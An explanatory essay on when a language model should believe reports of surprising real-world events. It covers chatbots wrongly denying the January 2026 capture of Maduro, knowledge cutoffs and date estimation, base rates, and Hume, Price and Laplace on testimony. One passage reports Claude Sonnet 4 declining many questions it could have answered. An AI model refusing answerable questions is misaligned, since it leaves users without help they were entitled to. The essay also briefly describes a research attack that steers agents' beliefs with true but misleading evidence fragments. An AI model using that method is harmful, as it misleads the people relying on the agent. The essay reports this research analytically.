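# When should a language model believe reports of surprising real-world events?

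## Two ways to be wrong about the news

A language model is a program that learns to write by training on a very large collection of text. Its developers stop adding to that collection on some date, and people then use the model for months or years. They ask it about events missing from its training text, and give it articles, messages and search results that describe them. Some of these accounts are astonishing but true, others are mistakes, jokes or inventions, and the model often has little besides the wording to judge them by. How far it should believe them is a question about probability and about testimony, which is what philosophers call learning something from another person's word. It is also a practical question for the companies that build chatbots.

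On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and President Trump announced it that morning. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked four AI products why the United States had done this, a question that presupposed the event. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those, and added Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers.

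Asked about the raid a few hours after it happened, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and that the question probably came from the kind of mix-up that sensational headlines and social media produce. Perplexity said that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records", that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", and that any claims to the contrary were likely misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Gemini answered correctly, Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Brian Barrett, Wired's executive editor, had asked him to explain the other two models' errors. The raid was too recent to be in any training data, so the two correct answers must have relied on a web search.

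People disagree about why the other two failed. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, blames the models, which he calls "inevitably stuck in the past". Wired described the wrong answers as expected behaviour. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, rejects that excuse in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It argues that ChatGPT failed because it didn't search, though it could, and notes that ChatGPT answered correctly when the Center repeated the question two days later. Perplexity's spokesman said the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

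Marcus is right about the model and the Tow Center is right about the product, but neither point explains why the denials were so confident. A program that hasn't checked the news doesn't know whether an event happened, so it has much better grounds for saying "I can't tell" than "That didn't happen". One Slashdot commenter observed that nobody would have complained if the chatbots had simply said they didn't know. Another had some sympathy for the chatbots, saying that if you told people at the turn of the century about that day's events, they "just wouldn't believe you".

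### What a model learned and what it is told

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. CJR gives the cutoff for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used as September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid. A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can recall without being shown a text. The term comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context is all the text available to the model in a conversation: the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions and comes first. A report is a statement in the context that some event happened in the world. Both news articles and questions can contain reports. For example, a user who asks why the United States captured Maduro is also reporting that it did.

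Every model in use has this gap between the world it learned and the world people ask about, even on the day of its release. The dates for three 2026 models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, and from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers OpenAI's model as sold through Amazon's cloud service.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Released | Retirement no sooner than | Age of its knowledge by then |
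|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2027 | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 8 September 2027 | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2027 | 14 months |

These are minimum figures, because when Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic was still offering Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model with a cutoff of February 2025. A model's knowledge also thins out before its cutoff. People go on writing about an event for years, so training data that ends in June will contain far less about May than data that ends a year later. Anthropic lists two cutoffs for each model, one for the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive.

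Developers know about the gap and fill parts of it by hand. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5, whose reliable knowledge ends with May, could not have learned of this in training. The system prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) recounts the episode, notes that Claude knows of it only from that notice, and tells the model to confirm the events and not deny the suspension. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares versions of these prompts on his blog, found that the earlier prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, the model would deny this without that line, because it had correctly learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election and mistook the new report for another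 false claim.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two similar experiments on a larger scale, in which people discussed a recent assassination or attempted assassination with a model trained before it happened. The researchers gave the model a fact base, drawn from major news organisations, that separated confirmed facts from debunked claims and from open questions, such as a gunman's motive. In the first experiment, this fact base was the model's only source on the event.

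Giving a model accurate reports in its context does not guarantee that its answer will reflect them. On 5 January, a journalist tested four chatbots for Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026). Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but still treated it as speculation. When the journalist later asked whether the operation was legal, ChatGPT answered that the event was fictitious and that Trump was not the sitting president.

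### Denial and acceptance

ChatGPT and Perplexity made false denials on the morning of the raid when they rejected a true report. The opposite mistake, false acceptance, is believing a false report. A chatbot would make this mistake if it offered condolences in response to the invented news that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

The surprising report that U.S. forces had captured Nicolás Maduro was true, but much of the visual evidence was fake, so both mistakes were possible. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined widely shared pictures of Maduro under guard at an airfield. The White House had confirmed the capture but had released no official image of him in custody, and a watermark detector showed that some of the pictures came from Google's image generator. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* found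 more fakes, while confirming that Maduro was in a New York jail and had pleaded not guilty. A model could have made a false denial by rejecting the capture because the photographs were fake, or a false acceptance by trusting the photographs because the capture was real.

False acceptance is common too. In the month of the raid, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested eleven leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, on ten provably false claims then in circulation. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Later results are mixed. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries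 above search results did worse. In the same week, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given them misinformation about fake content, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

A deliberate attacker can mislead a model much more effectively than stray rumours do. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an attack that shows a model only true fragments of evidence, arranged to suggest a story none of them establishes. All fourteen models tested accepted such stories, at an average rate of 74.4% for commercial models and 70.3% for open-weight models.

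It is easy to build a model that completely avoids one of these mistakes. In an invented example, sixty of a hundred surprising reports are true and forty are false. A model that believes them all makes forty false acceptances and no false denials, while one that doubts them all makes sixty false denials and no false acceptances. Neither can tell true reports from false ones. Nor can a model that believes every second report, which will on average get thirty true reports and twenty false ones wrong. A model with some judgement might believe fifty-four of the true reports and four of the false. It is better because it believes true reports much more often than false ones, 90% of the time compared with 10%. Raising or lowering both rates together only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

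A test that uses only true reports or only false ones is therefore misleading. Wired asked about one true event, so a chatbot that believes whatever it reads would have passed. A chatbot could get a perfect score on NewsGuard's audit, which consists of false claims, by answering "That didn't happen" every time.

A model can avoid both errors by neither confirming nor denying a report. Anthropic's November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 instructs it to do this when it cannot search and the claim is about events after May 2026 that it can't verify. That would have been a far better answer on 3 January than the two denials. But it doesn't tell the user whether the report is likely, and a model that answers every report this way separates true from false no better than one that doubts them all. The model also can't stay neutral when it has to act, such as when it is arranging somebody's trip to Caracas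 and must decide whether to book the flight.

### Odds before and after a report

To tell true reports from false ones, a model has to combine how likely the event was beforehand with how much evidence the report adds. Probability theory has a simple rule for this, which an everyday example can illustrate.

A friend texts you one morning that your railway line is closed. The line closes about one morning in fifty, so the prior, the probability of a closure before you take the text into account, is about 2%, or odds of roughly 1 to 50. She texts you on 60% of the mornings when the line is closed, and on 0.3% of the mornings when it is running, because she has misread a notice or mixed up two lines. The text is 200 times more probable if the line is closed than if it is running, so the likelihood ratio is 200. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 200 to 50, or 4 to 1. The posterior,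 the probability of a closure after you take the text into account, is therefore about 80%.

If the friend had been a practical joker who raises false alarms on 6% of ordinary mornings, the same message would have given a ratio of 10 and a posterior of about 17%.

A low prior was defensible in ChatGPT's reply about Maduro, since the United States seldom seizes a foreign head of state. But the reply blamed the question on headlines and online confusion, which amounts to saying that people would ask it about as often whether or not the raid had happened. That is a doubtful claim about what people type into chatbots, and it implies a likelihood ratio close to one. Even if it were right, the posterior would only have equaled the prior, leaving the raid unlikely but still possible. Perplexity's answer made the further mistake of being certain about a morning in January because Maduro had been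 in office in late 2025.

Research on language models sometimes uses the word "prior" more loosely, to mean whatever the model already believes about a subject. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) sorts about ten thousand invented facts by how strongly they clash with a model's knowledge, and says the model "has no prior to overcome" for those dated after its cutoff. Nothing the model has learned contradicts such facts, but it still has a prior in the sense used here. For example, it has read enough about past earthquakes to expect small ones to be common next year and catastrophic ones to be rare.

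### What it means for a model to believe something

Here, a model "believes" a report at 80% if it gives an 80% probability that the report is true, or if its choices fit that probability. The word doesn't imply that the model has inner experience, and the argument doesn't depend on whether it does.

Experimenters already judge belief from a model's answers, although they differ in what they count. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts that researchers had implanted in models, has a grader look for details that could only be correct if the false version were true, and for language that treats that version as settled. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* separates answers that assert a fact as the model's own knowledge from answers that go along with it but name the prompt as the source. This distinction matters a good deal for news, because "The article you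 pasted describes a raid" commits a model to much less than "there was a raid".

A model's actions can also differ from its stated beliefs. In the experiments with true but misleading fragments, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* recorded both the model's verdict on the rumour and the confidence it had given in an earlier written answer, and separately counted the runs in which that confidence was at least 0.8. If a travel program puts the chance of an airport closure at 90% and then books the flight anyway, with no reason to gamble, its booking implies a lower probability than the one it stated. A test that checks only the stated probability will miss the mistake that costs the traveller money.

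## Estimating how likely such an event was before the report

The railway line in the earlier example closed about one morning in fifty, which anybody with its record could check. A model has no record of the months after its cutoff, so it has to estimate how likely an event was from how often such events happened in the years it knows about and how much time has passed since the cutoff. Often it doesn't know how much time has passed, and it has to work this out early, because a change of government is unlikely within a week and close to certain within thirty years.

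### What day it is

Some products tell the model the current date. Willison found in August 2025 that OpenAI was sending it to GPT-5 in a hidden prompt, even when a programmer supplied a different system prompt. If nobody supplies the date, the model has to estimate it, and the AI industry's release habits are a fair guide.

Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* lists twenty models available on 16 September 2026, ten of which have a published cutoff. Those ten were released between about two and about thirteen months after their cutoffs, with a median of about five months. The longest gap was for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose a developer releases a model five months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the following year. The average conversation then takes place eleven months after the cutoff, so eleven months is a reasonable guess for a model with no other clue. Zero is a bad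 guess, because only the developer's own tests take place less than five months after the cutoff.

Some models stay available much longer. Meta's Llama 4, with a cutoff of August 2024, was still on Jozefiak's list two years later. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, whose data ends in August 2023, alongside Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

Models don't seem to make this allowance by default. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as the present in two ways. They asked for the year directly, for instance by requesting a story that begins with the current year. They also gave models the opening words "In 2024 there", with many different years, and found the first year at which "is", "are" or "will" became a more likely next word than "was"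 or "were". In models tuned to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the tuning data. After tuning, two versions of the open model OLMo 2 answered 2023 however the researchers phrased the question, and 2023 was also the most common year in the tuning data. The models had learned the year in which people wrote their texts, and such texts don't indicate that somebody will be using the model a year or two later.

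Models make this mistake in ordinary work. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), a user of the coding tool Cursor complained at the end of May 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4, then about a week old, kept adding "2024" to its web searches. Gemini 3 refused to accept that the year was 2025. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul, a user of Google's AI Studio, showed a model a picture of a log with a date in 2026, and the model thought the date was a bug. A date in a log is much better evidence of the current date than a guess from training data, so the model should have trusted the log.

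Stating the date helps, though perhaps not in every way. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the prompt, the models named that year 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses shifted to match it only 1.7% of the time. It isn't clear how much this matters for judging news, since a model could continue "In 2025 there" with "will" and still reason properly about 2025 when asked. But a developer shouldn't assume that a model that can state today's date has also allowed for the age of its other knowledge.

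### Where the model's knowledge ends

Counting forward from the cutoff only works if the cutoff is right. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn researchers that a stated cutoff is a guideline. Developers publish it to tell users when answers become unreliable, without guaranteeing that the training data contains nothing later. The date may cover only the main training text, while the human feedback that developers collect afterwards can include a small amount of later news.

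The researchers' example is a version of GPT-4o with a cutoff of October 2023. When asked when presidents Biden and Xi met in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. They admit the model may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. They suggest assuming that a model may have information from a few months after its stated cutoff, but none from after its release date except what the system prompt adds.

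A model's knowledge can also end well before the stated cutoff date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to find when their scores dropped. They also recorded the cutoff date each model gave for itself.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
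| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Sonnet 4's own answer is consistent with the searches that annoyed the Cursor user. Its first measured drop is harder to interpret, because the model declined 29% of questions about events before February 2023 and 47% of questions about events from then until December 2024. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model declining questions it could have answered.

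Tests show that models know less about events shortly before their training cutoff. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) gave models multiple-choice quizzes about dated events and found that accuracy fell gradually as the events became more recent. He attributes this gradual decline partly to lucky guesses about the near future and partly to the small share of recent events in training data. Claude Opus 5, with a published cutoff of May 2026, seemed to know no more than models whose data ended in January.

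The main cause, as noted earlier, is that much of the writing about an event comes later. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that new information may be too rare in the data to outweigh older facts. Coverage also varies by source, so *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines an "effective cutoff" that can differ from the developer's cutoff date and between parts of the training data. Reduced access to websites may be another cause. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that models' accuracy on news questions fell faster after September 2021, and mentions that since ChatGPT appeared, more websites have restricted the programs that collect training text.

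A model that estimates its training cutoff from where its knowledge becomes sparse will therefore place the cutoff too early, and as a result will also place the present too early. It should move both estimates later.

Thin coverage also weakens the argument "I would have heard of it". Suppose a model would remember 95% of major events from two years before its cutoff but only 40% of those from the final month. If we ignore false memories, failing to remember a reported event from two years back divides the odds that it happened by 20. For an event from the final month, the odds fall by a factor of less than two, so the model should treat the report almost as if the event were dated after the cutoff.

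### How old facts lose certainty

Once a model has a rough estimate of the elapsed time, it can work out how far to trust what it remembers. Suppose, for illustration, that national leaders leave office at a steady rate of 15 departures per 100 years served. Over 15 months, roughly the gap between ChatGPT's cutoff and the Maduro raid, the expected number of departures per leader is 0.15 × 1.25, or 0.1875. The chance that a given leader is still in office is then e^(−0.1875), or about 83%, which leaves about a 17% chance that the leader has gone.

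So the probability of a statement like "she is prime minister" falls from near certainty to 83% even without any news. If asked who the prime minister is, the model should still give her name, because no other name is more likely. But if it gives such answers for twenty countries, and changes of leader are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is about 2%.

A steady rate is a crude assumption for political changes that happen on a schedule. Joe Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race by September 2024, so a model whose knowledge ended that month should have been almost certain that someone else would be president by January 2026. A model should also take into account an election due a few weeks after its cutoff.

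A model's memory can also be wrong to begin with. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, analysed about 100 million statements extracted from GPT-4.1 and estimated that 75% were accurate. Many of the statements concerned obscure people and places, and a model's memory of who leads a large country is surely more reliable. If the model was 95% likely to be right about the leader at its cutoff, the chance that its memory is still right 15 months later is 0.95 × 0.83, or 79%.

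The wording of an answer can hide how old its information is. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that was asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replied that he "is still alive as of 2025". Foreman died on 21 March 2025. They call the reply reasonable given the training data. It would have been reasonable to say "he was alive when my training data ended", but "as of 2025" presents old information as current. Perplexity did the same when it used the phrase "as of late 2025" in its answer about Maduro.

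Less newsworthy facts also go out of date, and users are less likely to notice. When Pęzik and colleagues asked a Llama model indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action, its answer relied on older, laxer US thresholds. The answer left out that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff. A safety officer in Poland would have had no hint that the rules might have changed, though the example is imperfect because the US and EU rules can both be in force at once.

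### One surprise and some surprise

Much of what happens after a model's cutoff is stranger than a change of leader. The model needs to expect strange news in general while doubting most particular examples of it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible surprises, each with an independent 1 in 500 chance of happening between the cutoff and today. The chance that none happens is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 86%, even though each has only a 0.2% chance. On average, two will happen.

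A model therefore can't dismiss a text as fiction merely because it describes something shocking. If the model is well past its cutoff, a complete absence of shocking news would be a little odd. But the 86% doesn't raise the probability of any particular event, which is still 1 in 500 before the report.

The 86% depends heavily on the events being independent. Real surprises come in groups, as when one war brings sanctions, closed airspace and a fallen government. Suppose the same 1,000 events come in 100 groups of ten, and all ten events in a group happen together or not at all. Each event still has a 1 in 500 chance, and the average number of surprises is still two, but the chance of at least one surprise drops to about 18%. When surprises are grouped like this, a model should be more willing to believe a second strange report once it has good evidence for a first one from the same crisis.

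Nobody can list the thousand possibilities beforehand, so a more practical method is to look at past years in the training data and ask how many of each year's main events a well-informed person would have put below 1 in 500 the year before. This count can mislead if the events are described in too much detail. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in the test questions of *Are LLMs Prescient?*, which were generated from news articles. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a named Detroit street in early November 2024. A body was found there, though any sensible forecaster would have said no. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

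Any event seems very unlikely when described in enough detail. The model should therefore estimate the prior probability of a description that somebody might plausibly have written before the event, such as "a body is found in a trash can in Detroit this month".

### Choosing the comparison class

Forecasters take a rate from a group of past cases, called a reference class or comparison class. One event belongs to many such classes, so even sensible descriptions of it can give very different priors. The table below shows this for a report that foreign troops have captured a president, using invented yearly rates. It assumes a gap of 15 months, 190 countries and independent events.

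| What happens to the leader | Invented yearly rate | Chance for one named leader | Chance for at least one of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves office for any reason | 15 in 100 | 17% | Almost certain |
| Is overthrown | 1 in 100 | 1.2% | 91% |
| Is captured by foreign troops | 1 in 5,000 | 0.025% | 5% |

The prior for the named leader is nearly 700 times as high in the top row as in the bottom one. The bottom row is the right one for judging whether troops captured the president, and the top row for judging whether he is still president. Leaders often leave office, but that doesn't make a report of capture more likely to be true. ChatGPT confused the two questions when it rejected the report of Maduro's capture and also said that he was still in power. Even if the report had been false, he might have died or resigned since September 2024.

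Narrow classes fit the report better but contain few cases, sometimes none. A count of zero doesn't justify a probability of zero, which would leave no room for a report to change the model's estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance that something happens next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where it has happened s times in n trials. If an event has never happened in 7,000 combined years of leaders' service, this rule gives it a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per leader per year. The rule assumes that every possible rate was equally plausible before the counting began. This tends to overestimate the chance of very odd events, so the result is better treated as a rough upper guess.

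The model can then adjust the class average for known circumstances. A president who is under indictment abroad, with a hostile fleet off his coast, runs a far greater risk than most. If his risk were fifty times the average, his figure in the bottom row would rise from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 80.

A model has to be careful when it treats calm at its training cutoff as evidence of safety. If there was no fleet at the cutoff, an invasion the following week was less likely than average. Fifteen months later, the absence of a fleet at the cutoff is weak evidence because one has had time to arrive, so the estimate should move back towards the long-run rate.

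Paleka and colleagues give an example that shows how useful such adjustments are. Suppose one of 100 cardinals is about to become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. On this one election the second forecaster scores worse for calibration, because one in five of the 10% predictions came true, but the forecast is clearly more useful. The class average is a good starting point for a model reading the news, and the model should adjust it when it knows something specific about the case.

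### A model whose knowledge ends in 1930

Most models are only a year or two out of date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) studied the effect of a much longer gap in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Talkie, only on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day" and measured how surprising each one was to the model.

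Their measure is bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter. A text has more bits when the model gives it a lower probability, and each extra bit halves that probability. If one 100-letter description scores 0.1 bits per byte higher than another of the same length, it has ten more bits in total, so the model gives it about one thousandth of the probability.

Average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise is expected if the world drifts away from what a model knows. The levelling off is harder to interpret, because events of 2005 must have been harder to foresee from 1930 than those of 1965. The measure also covers the wording of a report, so an unfamiliar name or a word like "television" adds to the surprise even when the event is routine. These scores are therefore not the priors a model needs to judge a report, although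 they do show that estimating how likely an event was gets harder with distance from the cutoff.

Talkie also shows how hard it is to enforce even a deliberate cutoff. Its makers filtered the training text for anachronisms, but later material still got through. Modern documents can carry the wrong date, and old books can have new introductions or footnotes. Asked who was president in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. According to Levine and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

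Any doubts Talkie expresses about a second world war are hard to interpret for that reason. They may reflect the outlook of 1930, or Talkie may have learned a few leaked facts that are outweighed by a much larger amount of older text. Doubt would have been reasonable in 1930, though ruling out such a war would have been a mistake even then. A careful forecaster that year might have given a second world war a one in ten chance of starting within ten years, and the outbreak of war in 1939 would not have proved that estimate wrong.

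## How far one report should move the estimate

A model's prior determines how surprising it should find an event, and the likelihood ratio determines how far a report of the event should change its estimate. Much of the theory behind this ratio comes from eighteenth-century arguments about miracles, which dealt with how to respond when a fairly reliable witness reports something very improbable.

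### Hume's rule and Price's reply

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the miracle itself. If someone told Hume that a dead man had come back to life, he would compare the probability that the speaker was lying or mistaken with the probability that it had really happened, and reject the less probable explanation.

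Let p be the prior probability of the event, h the chance of the report if the event happened, and f the chance of the same report if it didn't. The chance of a true report is then p × h, and the chance of a false one is (1 − p) × f. Once the report has arrived, the event is more likely than not if p × h is larger than (1 − p) × f. If the prior is 1 in 500 and the event would certainly have produced the report, f has to be below 1 in 499 to meet this condition.

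Richard Price, a minister who also wrote on the mathematics of insurance, replied to Hume in 1767. John Earman reprints the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), along with his own attack on Hume. Price's main point was that people believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony all the time, and are right to. Any particular lottery result is very improbable, yet an ordinary report is enough to convince us of it. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and a newspaper misprints one winning number in a thousand. A misprint is then a thousand times more likely than a win for any given ticket, but readers are still right to believe the number the newspaper prints.

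Price also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man being struck dead by lightning. A reader who rejected every story because newspaper errors are more common than such events would be wrong about six or so of the nine. Price concluded that improbability as such doesn't make testimony less reliable. He thought that if a witness is right nine times in ten, whatever the witness reports is 90% likely to be true.

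### Laplace's two urns

Hume's rule seems right for reports of resurrections, and Price's rule seems right for reports of lottery results. Pierre-Simon Laplace explained why in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), using the example of a witness who reports draws from two urns and is right nine times in ten.

One urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets. Somebody draws a ticket, and the witness announces number 79. This can come about in two ways:

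- Ticket 79 came out and the witness reported it correctly. The chance is 1/1000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000.
- Some other ticket came out (999/1000), the witness got it wrong (1/10), and out of the 999 wrong numbers he happened to name 79 (1/999). Multiplying these gives 1/10,000.

True announcements of 79 are therefore nine times as common as false ones, so the posterior is 9/10. The low prior of 1 in 1,000 does not make the witness any less believable.

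The other urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball. A ball is drawn, and the witness says it is white. The chance of a true report is again 1/1000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000. But the chance of a false report is now 999/1000 × 1/10, or 999/10,000, because a witness who gets a black ball wrong can only call it white. The posterior probability that the ball is white is 9/(9 + 999) = 9/1008, a little under 1%.

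| | Ticket 79 | White ball |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 999 | 1 to 999 |
| Chance of the report if it is true | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Chance of the same report if it is false | 1/9,990 | 1/10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8,991 | 9 |
| Posterior | 9/10 | 9/1008 |

The witness and the prior are the same in both columns, but the number of false reports he could make differs. With tickets, his errors are spread over 999 wrong numbers and rarely land on 79. With balls, whenever he is wrong about a black ball, he says it was white.

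Laplace, in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, poses both problems for an urn of any size. With n tickets, the posterior probability that the announced ticket was drawn is always 9/10, because adding tickets makes true and false announcements of that number rarer at the same rate. The posterior probability that the ball drawn was white is 9/(n + 8) for an urn of n balls, which falls to about 1 in 111,000 when there are a million.

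Price missed this distinction. He claimed that if a witness who is right nine times in ten reports drawing the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones, the odds are still nine to one that the report is true. The chance of a true report of black is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, and the chance of a false one is 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099, so the probability that the ball was black is 1 in 12.

Price's newspaper example still holds, though, because he and Laplace use "right two times in three" differently. Laplace's figure is the share of draws that the witness describes correctly, whatever is drawn, whereas Price's is the share of the newspaper's uncommon stories that turn out to be true, so it already accounts for how uncommon they are. If a model knows that two thirds of a website's exclusive stories turn out to be true, it can start with a probability of about 67% for a typical one. It should lower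 that estimate for surprise only if the story is much stranger than the site's usual exclusives.

### Bets, coincidences and passing mentions

A witness may have a reason to prefer one wrong answer. In Laplace's next example, the witness has staked money on ticket 79 and would name it in one of every nine false announcements, instead of one in 999. The chance of a false report of 79 rises from 1/10,000 to 111/10,000, and the posterior probability that 79 was drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%. Even if the stake made him certain to announce 79 whenever it was drawn, the posterior would reach only 10/121, or about 8%.

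Price observed that we would believe a report that number 1500 came out first in a lottery, but hesitate if we heard it was number 1, although the two are equally likely. Number 1 makes a better story, so people have more reason to invent it. He also imagined a company of friends who bet that a certain number will come out first. They will doubt a report of that number from a man who knows about the bet, but believe it from a stranger who has never heard of it.

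In another of Price's examples, a man says that while passing through the Guildhall he heard the lottery officials draw numbers matching his age, the day of the month and the year, one after another. Hardly anyone would believe him. But if he mentions only the numbers and his listener notices the coincidence, there is no reason for doubt.

A model can use a report's purpose as a clue to its reliability. A headline saying that an invasion has closed a port may have been written to attract readers. A shipping company's notice that mentions the closure in a list of delayed routes is better evidence, other things being equal, because the company was trying to tell customers about their parcels. Forgers could imitate shipping notices too, but they rarely do.

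Two reports that are each ordinary by themselves can also be extraordinary in combination. Laplace gives the example of one witness who reports seeing a man dead two weeks ago and another who reports seeing him alive yesterday. He then imagines an urn with a million white balls and another with a million black ones. Somebody moves a ball from one urn, chosen at random, to the other, then draws a ball from the urn that received it. One witness reports that the first ball was white, another reports that the second was white, and each witness is right nine times in ten. Both reports can be right only if a white ball was added to the million black ones and then drawn out again. The chance of that, given the reports, is 81/18,000,082, or roughly 1 in 220,000. If the two reports had been about unrelated pairs of urns, the chance that both were right would have been 81%.

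A model that reads many documents at once will find some that are unremarkable alone but conflict with each other. For example, an obituary of a minister may be dated 2 May, while a photograph shows him opening a bridge on 5 May. One of them probably has the wrong date or the wrong man, and even if neither does, other ordinary explanations are more likely than a resurrection.

### Whether news is more like tickets or balls

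News can resemble either urn. The previous section's example had 1,000 possible surprises, each with a 1 in 500 chance of happening between a model's cutoff and today. Suppose a newspaper has a 95% chance of reporting any that happens, and prints an average of 0.2 false reports of such surprises over the same period. All these figures are illustrative.

If the false reports are spread evenly over the 1,000 possibilities, the chance of a false report of any particular one is 0.0002. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.0002, or 4,750, and the posterior is about 90%. Counting reports gives the same result. The paper will print an average of about 1.9 true reports of surprises and 0.2 false ones, and 1.9 out of 2.1 is about 90%.

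Now suppose that all the false reports concern one event, the death of a very famous singer. The ratio for that event is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75, and the posterior is below 1%. The newspaper makes as many errors as before, but a reader should now expect them in reports of this event.

Most hoaxes probably fall between the ticket 79 and white ball cases, and many are about a small number of celebrities, wars and elections. A report that a provincial mayor has resigned over a drainage contract is much closer to ticket 79, because hardly anybody would invent it. The denial of Donald Trump's second presidency that Willison described looks more like the white ball, because false claims that Trump was the rightful president were already common. But a report that he took office on 20 January 2025 is more specific, and few of the older false claims would have matched it.

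### Earman's case against Hume, and a defence

Earman thinks Hume's rule has almost no content when stated in terms of probability. He argues that it most naturally means a miracle is credible only if, given the testimony, it is more probable than not. This is true by definition, since that is what "credible" means here. George Campbell, a Scottish critic of Hume, made much the same complaint in 1762. Earman is also unimpressed by the modern slogan that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, because everyone in the eighteenth-century debate already accepted it.

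Earman's more serious objection is to Hume's claim that completely uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against a miracle. Earman takes this to mean that after enough observations without an exception, the probability of an exception is zero, and no report could raise it. Scientists don't reason like this. Physicists have watched vast numbers of protons without seeing one decay, and they still spend money on experiments to look for it.

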